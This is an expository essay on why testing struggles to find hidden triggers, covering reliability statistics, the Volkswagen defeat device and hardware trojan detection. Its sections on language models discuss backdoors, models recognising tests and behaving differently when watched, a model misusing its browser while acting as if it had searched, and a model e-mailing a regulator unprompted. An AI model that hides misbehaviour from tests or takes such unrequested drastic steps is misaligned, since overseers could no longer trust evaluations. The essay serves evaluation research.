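Polynomials are the standard example. Suppose a program should compute x², and the tester knows that it computes some polynomial of degree at most 2. If the program returns 0, 1 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, it is correct for every input. The difference between its polynomial and x² has degree at most 2 and is zero at those three inputs. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most two zeros, so the difference must be zero everywhere. By the same argument, d + 1 tests are enough for degree d. Howden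 developed this idea into a testing method in *Algebraic Program Testing* (1978).

This method depends on knowing the degree. To hide a trigger at one of N possible inputs, an attacker needs a difference that is zero at the other N − 1, so its degree must be at least N − 1. A tester can sometimes get a bound on the degree from the code. If a program uses only additions, subtractions and k multiplications, its degree is at most 2^k. With four multiplications, the degree is at most 16, so 17 tests are enough to rule out a trigger.

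But the bound doubles with each multiplication, so an attacker can make it very large with a short program. Suppose the program calculates modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The expression 1 − (x − 73519)^(p−1) is then 1 at x = 73519 and 0 at every other input, by Fermat's little theorem. If p is about two billion, a program can compute this expression with about 60 multiplications by squaring repeatedly. Its degree is p − 1, so the tester needs p tests, which means trying every input.

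### Combinations of settings

Combinatorial testing assumes, from experience, that most failures depend on only a few inputs at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a word processor with ten on/off font settings, such as bold and underline. These settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but if every failure depends on at most three settings, the tests only have to include every on/off combination of each set of three.

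There are 120 ways to choose three settings from ten, and each choice has eight on/off combinations, which makes 960 combinations. One test covers 120 of these, one for each choice of three settings, so at least eight tests are needed. Kuhn and colleagues show a set of 13 that covers all 960. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so the method remains practical for systems with many more settings.

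How many factors do real failures involve? Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. The 2010 guide sets their results beside those for other kinds of software:

| Factors needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
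|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of reported failures that a combination of at most this many factors sets off*

On this evidence, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though with no guarantee of finding every defect. But the evidence includes only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls came with enough detail to count the factors. A failure that requires a combination of twelve factors would probably never have been reported.

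The 2004 paper also limits the claim to software whose inputs take few values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The trigger x = 73519 shows why the number of values matters. It involves a single factor, so by the table's measure it is among the easiest to set off, but testers can't try all 4.3 billion values of x. They divide the values into a few classes, assume that all the values in a class behave alike, and test one or two from each. Since 73519 is grouped with harmless values, it is unlikely to be tested.

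Treating every value separately brings back the original problem, since covering all combinations of four tokens takes at least as many tests as there are four-token triggers.

We can infer even less about an attacker from these data, because they describe honest mistakes. Such mistakes may involve few factors simply because ordinary code does. In the avionics code that Kuhn and colleagues examined, 74% of the branches depended on one variable and 98% on at most three. An attacker, however, can write a trigger that requires all ten font settings to have particular values. The 13 tests have a 1.3% chance of including those values if the attacker picks them at random, and no chance if the attacker has seen the tests and avoids them.

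### Failure-free hours

An engineer can also test a program by running it under realistic conditions and counting the hours without a failure, rather than checking whether the tests have reached every part of it. For civil airliners, the usual requirement is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

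A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, establishing a failure rate of no more than 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence takes three times as long, or about 342,000 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter case, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour flight. The expected time to the first failure is then 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

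Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long to show that a program meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would cause failures less and less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large real systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

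These figures assume that testing runs at about the speed of real use. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Running at ten times real speed, 100,000 emulators could get through the 1.14 million years in about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure that judges the outputs is correct.

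Even a billion genuine failure-free hours are no evidence about an attacker who is waiting for a particular day to send the trigger.

### What other evidence can add

Nobody judges an aircraft on test hours alone. Engineers also know who wrote the software, how they worked and what they have built before. Littlewood and Strigini ask how far such knowledge can close the gap. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

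t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another billion is about one in a million. This observer has to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a billion more with even odds. An observer with a stronger prior belief needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 has to believe in the million hours almost from the start.

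A good record gives only limited support for such a belief. Suppose a company has built n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about its methods. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes, the next system has a one in twelve chance of failing. This estimate also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software.

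Engineers also gain confidence from redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli show that this calculation depends on the assumption of independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. To show that the versions of a flight control program don't share a rare failure, an engineer would have to test the combined system for as long as it would take to test a single ultra-reliable program.

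Proofs help too, but they can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, as Intel's experience showed. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that all this evidence combined supports a somewhat stronger claim than any part alone, though usually not one close to 10^-9. They recommend designing the plant or aircraft so that it doesn't depend on such a claim. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

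The aviation standard sets no numerical failure rate for software, because its drafters trusted no method of measuring one. By contrast, IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Some engineers cite the 1993 papers to defend the aviation approach. Littlewood and Strigini reject this use of their argument and deny having set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4, on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people are willing to collect.

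Their 2011 article puts more weight on the probability that a program has no faults at all. Code reviews and proofs are direct evidence for this, but they give little evidence of whether a program fails once in 10^8 or once in 10^9 hours. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs and whatever inputs it receives. This also covers hidden triggers, because a perfect program has none. But the assessor's 99% would have to allow for sabotage, and a company's record of avoiding honest mistakes is weak evidence about whether someone has sabotaged the program.

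### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every input, so running it on a single picture can execute nearly all of its code. What the network does with the picture depends on the weights. The lookup table also reaches full coverage after one test.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In their experiments, a few random inputs executed all of the code but left most of the neurons uncovered. Their tool searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several networks for the same task disagree, and it found thousands of errors.

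This left open whether the coverage or the search for disagreement had exposed the errors. Zenan Li and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between coverage measures of this kind and the number of natural test inputs that a network got wrong. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the networks towards certain outputs.

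Neuron coverage is also doubtful in principle as a test for hidden triggers. A backdoor can respond to a pattern across many neurons, each of which fires on some ordinary input, so tests can cover every neuron without producing the pattern. Covering every pattern is infeasible, since even 1,000 neurons that are either on or off have 2^1000 possible patterns.

Shide Zhou and colleagues (2025) have since used coverage measures on language models to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Jailbreaks activated neurons differently enough from ordinary requests that the researchers could detect them as they arrived. This method doesn't show whether a model has been tested enough.

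### Estimating failures rarer than the tests

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests. Several methods try to say more by also recording how each test went.

One comes from fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. In 2018, Marcel Böhme compared this to a biologist's search for new species. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably more to find. Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10,000 random inputs, and 20 of them each followed a path through the program that no other input followed. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input follows a new path is 20 in 10,000. If every undiscovered bug lies on a new path, the chance that the next input reveals one is no higher than this.

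The estimate assumes the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep the inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ordinary estimators then seriously understate the risk, and proposes corrected ones. A trigger in a lookup table breaks the other assumption, because the input that sets it off follows the same path through the code as the other inputs.

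In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a refusal in one test may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. For some behaviours, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear.

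The forecast extends the trend among the riskiest prompts to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of e^-20, or about two in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has e^-10, or about one in 22,000. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of e^-5, or about one in 148, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have e^-2.5, or about one in twelve. A developer could then expect harmful answers after release even though 1,000 test prompts had produced none. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set.

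They tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts rather than using only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

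Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model. They checked forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as were in the test set. Their forecasts can work because harmful answers become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next. A well-made backdoor may not produce this gradual increase. If a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one on every prompt without the trigger, the ten riskiest test prompts will be the same for both models, and so will the forecast.

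The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has studied a more general version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, defines low-probability estimation as finding the chance that a model's output has some property when the inputs come from a known distribution. Plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, because both almost always produce zero failures. Wu and Hilton tested alternatives on small language models, using the choice of one particular next token as the rare event.

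Importance sampling, one of these alternatives, makes rare inputs more common in testing and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a certain word, and the word appears in one input in a million. A tester who puts the word into one input in ten will see about 100 failures in 1,000 tests. The tester weights each failure by 1/100,000, because the word is 100,000 times as common in the tests, and gets an estimated failure rate of one in a million. But the tester has to know which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton's methods use the model's internals to search for them.

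They also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failing input. It fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and estimates how much of that distribution would produce the failure. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. It breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step with a modest number of samples. If one input in ten reaches the first level of some score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine levels, the probability of reaching the last is 10^-9.

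This works only if the score rises as inputs get closer to causing the failure. If a four-token trigger has no effect until all four tokens are in place, an input with three of them may score no higher than an input with none, leaving the tester no first level to aim for.

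## Volkswagen's emissions software: a trigger tied to the test itself

A failure rate measured in testing is weak evidence of how a system behaves in normal use if the system can detect the test. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold diesel cars in the United States that had full emissions controls during official tests and weaker ones in normal driving. They sold about 590,000 of these cars, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

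The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. FTP-75, the main American cycle, lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. The profile and the conditions are public, so anyone can repeat the test and compare results, but the manufacturer also knows exactly what the test will look like.

### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

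The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road, mostly in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, on the FTP-75 test cycle, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

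The conditions should have favoured the cars. None of them showed a fault code, and the road measurements began with warm engines, which avoided the higher emissions that usually follow a cold start. The third car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so a car could meet it on ordinary roads.

On a trip of nearly 4,000 km, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A short drive on a level motorway could have failed to reveal the excess emissions.

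The measurements also couldn't explain the difference. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, and in September 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted the cheating. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the signs the software used to recognise a test included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

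### Why more runs of the same test add nothing

The payload was the weaker emissions control, and the trigger was any sign that the car was not on an official test. The trigger probability ε was therefore almost zero in testing, although the trigger was present in nearly every real drive. Even ten thousand clean runs of FTP-75 would confirm only that the car is clean on that test. If ε is exactly zero, Srivastava's lower bound on the error for random tests is the same for any number of tests.

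A single drive under ordinary conditions would almost certainly contain the trigger. The tester doesn't have to know how the software recognises a test, only that it might. The drive can also be done in a laboratory. In a letter to Volkswagen that November, CARB (2015) described running an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg through unusual laboratory cycles, which exposed the same behaviour in both. By then the EPA had announced it would add such screening to its checks, and CARB had told manufacturers it would use enhanced tests for diesel cars.

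An unusual cycle has to differ clearly from the official ones, because the software treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. It worked this way because classifying a test as a road drive could make the car fail certification, while classifying a road drive as a test only made the car run clean for a while.

### Finding the trigger in the code

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, looked for the trigger inside the engine-control software. They first analyzed it by hand, using code and manufacturer documents that car tuners trade online. They found that the software repeatedly compared the distance driven with the distance expected at that point in various test cycles. Once the car had deviated from every cycle, the software switched to its road settings.

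The researchers then wrote CurveDiff, a program that searches for this comparison without running the code. It finds places where the code uses the elapsed time to look up values on two curves and then tests whether the distance driven lies between those values. CurveDiff then extracts the curves and checks whether a published test cycle fits between them.

CurveDiff analysed 924 of 963 firmware images, taking less than two minutes each on average. It found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them. In 333, at least one of the comparisons was active. These numbers don't measure the share of cars that used a defeat device, since the images came from tuners and Volkswagen's portal for repair shops.

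This search worked because the software had to contain a description of the test to recognise it, and the official test cycles are public. Someone looking for an arbitrary secret trigger has no published description to compare the code with.

Even so, CurveDiff can only find devices of roughly this design. Contag and colleagues found by hand what they describe as a defeat device in the Fiat 500X. It used a timer, and after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper was written. A tester who suspected a timer could have checked for one by running the engine for an hour.

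### Language models that recognise tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Researchers measure this by showing a model transcripts and asking whether each comes from a test or from real use. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

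*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Joe Needham and colleagues found scores for recognising tests of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed models working as agents. On their own benchmark of 746 transcripts, Li and colleagues measured scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for twelve models. The newest tested model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Larger models also seem to recognise tests better, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal activity of all six models it examines differs between test prompts and real ones.

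These studies measure what models can do when asked. Models raise the possibility of a test less often on their own. The UK AI Security Institute gave models the chance to sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower limits on how often the models noticed a possible test, because a model can notice one without mentioning it.

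Some tests are very easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

Suppose a model misbehaved whenever it took a conversation for real use, and judged this as accurately as GPT-5.2 did. On the tests that GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% of the time, the model would misbehave 1.1% of the time (ε = 1.1%), so about 270 independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognised every test, running more of them would not expose the misbehaviour, as with FTP-75. A model could also copy Volkswagen's safety margin by behaving well whenever it was unsure.

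Telling models that they are being tested can change their behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on how far models' own values bias their answers. The bias fell in almost all of the models when they were told that the prompt was part of an evaluation, though a model that merely suspects a test may react less. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity linked to test awareness, which changed safety-relevant behaviour.

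A model may instead behave worse in an obvious simulation because it infers that its actions have no consequences there.

### How far realistic tests narrow the gap

Emissions testers could take a finished car onto the road, but releasing a language model to see whether it is safe would defeat the purpose of the test. Researchers therefore try to make tests look like real use.

Souly and colleagues imitated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave models ordinary coding tasks based on their institute's own use. The models then had to tell these sessions from real ones. The best model got 62% right, and most did worse than chance. But when the tasks offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models could still recognise the test because the task itself was suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems, because the model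 would probably also suspect a test if the same task came up in real use.

Other audits use a second language model to play the user and simulate the results of the tested model's actions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the tested model criticise each of the auditor's moves and choose the most realistic version. Afterwards, they showed the model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

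| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Audit with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

*How often the model judged the audit more realistic than a real conversation*

The audits became more realistic, but all four models could still usually tell the difference. Concerning behaviour increased in three of them and decreased in GPT-5.5.

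OpenAI's method is closer to a road test. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the simulated rates for GPT-5.2 were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

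The method has trouble with agents, whose next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. When another model had to invent the results of tool calls, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving that model the original session, the matching code and records of past tool calls, among other aids, raised this to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

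### Triggers that testing can find

Replaying real conversations can expose a trigger that nobody has thought of, if the trigger comes up often enough in use. GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found in a retrospective check that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release, without the auditors needing to know which requests set it off.

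An inaccurate simulation can give a badly wrong estimate of how many conversations need to be checked. In GPT-5.4, a later model, calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 real conversations, so a random sample of about 8,500 would have had a 95% chance of including a case. The simulation had predicted only 1.7 per 100,000, and at that rate a 95% chance would require about 176,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

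Rarer triggers soon become impractical to find this way. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

To find a rare trigger, the tester has to guess what kind of situation might cause trouble and create it on purpose. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as e-mailing a regulator. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, this happened when the model had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down, and no human it could reach. Nobody had planted this trigger, and the auditors found it from behaviour alone. The more realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 responded to them by raising its concerns through the normal channels. Making a test more typical of everyday use can therefore hide a trigger that depends on an unusual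 situation.

Volkswagen's trigger was common in use, and its general type was easy to guess. In the early 1990s, General Motors had sold Cadillacs that changed their fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which it never was in official tests at the time. Contag and colleagues recount that the company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Regulators therefore had good reason to vary their tests long before 2014.

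Neither replayed conversations nor a good guess is likely to find an arbitrary phrase that an attacker has kept secret and not yet used.

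## Hardware trojans: aimed test patterns and images of the chip

Most companies that design chips send the finished layout to an outside foundry. Anyone who can alter the files on the way there, or inside the foundry, can add a hardware trojan. The attacker can choose any trigger, much like a secret phrase in a language model. But the trigger must be built from gates and wires, and the designers know every gate and wire that belongs in the chip. Testers can therefore target the signals an attacker would probably use, and inspectors can look for extra gates.

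### A few extra gates

Every wire in a digital chip carries a signal that is 0 or 1 at any moment, and some signals almost always have the same value. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. If it has two independent inputs that are each 1 half the time, it outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If a second AND gate combines that output with another such input, it outputs 1 an eighth of the time, and after a long chain of these gates the signal is nearly always 0. Engineers call such a signal rare, and it is active when it takes its unusual value.

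The simplest trojan adds an AND gate that takes several rare signals as inputs, and an XOR gate on some other wire. When all the rare signals are active at once, the AND gate outputs 1 and the XOR gate flips the other wire's value. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, also describe trojans with a counter, which fire only after the rare signals have coincided a certain number of times. Others use a capacitor that gains charge each time a nearby wire switches, and fire if the wire switches often enough in a short time.

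Suppose a trigger needs eight independent signals to be active at once, and each is active 5% of the time. This happens with probability 0.05^8, or in about four of every 10^11 random test patterns, where a pattern is one setting of all the circuit's inputs. For a 95% chance of setting off the trojan, a tester needs about 77 billion random patterns. At a million patterns a second, they take 21 hours, which is tolerable for a finished chip. But if each signal is active only 0.1% of the time, the probability is 10^-24, and reaching the same 95% chance takes about 95 billion years.

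Trying every possible trigger is also slow. A circuit with 1,000 rare signals has about 4 × 10^10 possible four-signal triggers. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues point out in *MERO* (2009) that even a circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. That circuit has about 10^11 possible trojans, because each trigger can have its payload on many wires.

However, one pattern can test many triggers at once. If it activates 100 of the 1,000 rare signals, it tests all 3.9 million four-signal triggers that use only those 100. In the best case, about 10,600 such patterns would cover all 4 × 10^10 triggers. The 13 tests for ten font settings saved work in the same way. The tester can also target the rare signals, because simulating the original design shows which ones they are.

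The impossibility argument is based on the assumption that, for all the tester knows, the system could compute any function. Aimed tests rely on a narrower assumption, that the chip computes what its designers intended apart from a small addition that takes its inputs from a few rare signals. They may miss a trojan that doesn't fit this description.

### MERO

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MERO, builds a set of patterns in five steps:

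1. Simulate the original design on 100,000 random patterns, and list every signal that takes one of its two values at most 20% of the time.
2. Sort the random patterns by the number of rare signals each one activates, highest first.
3. Go through the sorted patterns and flip the bits of each one at a time. Keep a flip if the pattern then activates more of the rare signals that still need activations.
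4. Add the altered pattern to the test set if it activates at least one of those signals.
5. Stop when the set has activated every rare signal at least N times. In most of the experiments, N was 1,000.

The tester then runs the patterns on the real chip and compares its outputs with those of the simulated design.

MERO activates each signal many times without targeting particular combinations, so a trigger fires only if all its signals happen to be active at once. Suppose the patterns activate one of a trigger's signals 1,000 times, and each of its other signals is independently active in a tenth of those patterns. A two-signal trigger then fires about 100 times, and a four-signal trigger about once. A six-signal trigger has a 1% chance of firing at all.

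Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on eight public benchmark circuits, using random samples of triggers made from rare signals.

| Test patterns | Two-signal triggers fired | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard factory tests | 74.6% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

*Average over eight circuits*

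The factory tests did badly because they are designed to find manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0, and a few well-chosen patterns can find most of those. MERO did better than random testing with about 85% fewer patterns. Some trojans were triggered but went undetected because the wrong value never reached an output.

Many of the sampled triggers were much easier to set off than the eight-signal one above. Four independent signals that are each active 20% of the time are all active at once in one of every 625 patterns on average, but an attacker would choose rarer signals.

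### Choosing the combinations

Later methods work out which rare signals can be active together and then look for a pattern that activates them all. Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, give an example with six input bits, a to f, and four rare signals:

- A is active when a and b are both 1.
- B is active when e is 0.
- C is active when e is 0, or when c and d are both 0.
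- D is active when e and f are both 1.

B and D can never be active together, because one needs e to be 0 and the other needs it to be 1. But A, B and C are compatible. The pattern 110100 activates all three, so it tests every trigger an attacker could build from them.

For a real circuit, the program builds a graph with a point for each rare signal and a line between any two that can be active together. It then looks for cliques, groups of points where every pair is joined by a line. For each clique, a solver tries to find a pattern that activates the whole group. This step can fail even though every pair is compatible. For example, any two of the signals x, y and "exactly one of x and y" can be 1 together, but all three cannot.

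An earlier clique method, TARMAC, gives the solver a logical formula for each rare signal, but the formulas become unmanageable in large designs. Jayasena and Mishra instead use automatic test pattern generation (ATPG), a standard factory tool that finds a pattern to expose a possible defect. To expose a wire stuck at 0, a pattern has to set that wire to 1. An engineer can therefore activate a rare signal by asking the tool for a pattern that would expose the signal being stuck at its usual value.

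On seven benchmark circuits with up to 12,204 gates, this method detected all the sampled trojans, which had triggers of one to six signals. TARMAC detected 73% and MERO 30%. In one of these circuits, c2670, MERO detected 28%, though Chakraborty and colleagues had reported 90% for four-signal trojans there. Coverage therefore depends heavily on which trojans researchers sample and how they implement the method.

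Test patterns that detect every trojan in a random sample may still miss others that an attacker could use. If the patterns detect all of 1,000 randomly sampled trojans, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss at most 0.3% of the population. The circuit c5315 has 443 rare signals and up to 1.6 billion possible four-signal triggers, and 0.3% of 1.6 billion is nearly five million.

Coverage also fell when Jayasena and Mishra tested larger designs. They used the 130 rarest signals in each design and triggers of up to ten signals.

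| Design | Signals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One part of an AES encryption circuit | 2,056 | 100% |
| Whole AES circuit | 90,956 | 91.2% |
| Digital signature circuit | 107,925 | 82.3% |
| RISCY processor | 352,968 | 59.1% |
| RISCV-UE processor | 497,843 | 54.8% |

Generating the patterns for the largest processor took more than six days. That processor has 19,481 signals that are active less than 1% of the time, so the 130 in the experiment are a small fraction of those an attacker could use. Commercial chips are often larger still. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) gives their size as hundreds of thousands to millions of connections, far more than the public benchmarks.

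Other researchers have tried to use fewer patterns. *DETERRENT* (2022) uses reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, to find large sets of compatible rare signals. On average it needed 169 times fewer patterns than TARMAC and another earlier method, and it covered more triggers. For c2670, eight patterns covered every four-signal trigger in the test. But *TrojanForge* (2024) selected the candidate signals differently and reports that the same eight patterns then missed some triggers.

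### Triggers in the design code

Chip companies also buy parts of their designs from other firms, often as code in a language such as Verilog. A trojan in this code can sit in a branch that almost never runs, such as "if x = 73519". In *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution*, Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues apply concolic testing to trojans. This method can reach such a branch without guessing the number.

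The tool first simulates the design on an ordinary input, say x = 5, and records the conditions that determined the simulation's path, including "x is not 73519". It then reverses this condition and uses a solver to find an input that meets the new set of conditions. One solver call returns x = 73519, replacing a search through 4.3 billion values, and the next simulation runs the hidden branch.

If the trigger is an assignment, the tool first rewrites it as a branch. For example, if a trojan fires when two large counters overflow at the same moment, the tool rewrites the trigger as "if both counters overflow, then fire". Because the tool follows one path at a time, it can handle designs too large for a full proof. Ahmed and colleagues steer it towards the rare branches, since exploring every path equally could take too long.

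A company that buys a finished processor may have neither the code nor the layout. *COVERT* (2026) handles this case by first studying rare events, such as unusual internal states, in a processor whose design is public. A language model then writes programs meant to cause similar events in the processor under test. On two open-source processors that stood in for bought ones, the programs covered more than 80% of triggers based on the rarest 5% of events. The method works to the extent that processors resemble one another.

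### What the aimed patterns miss

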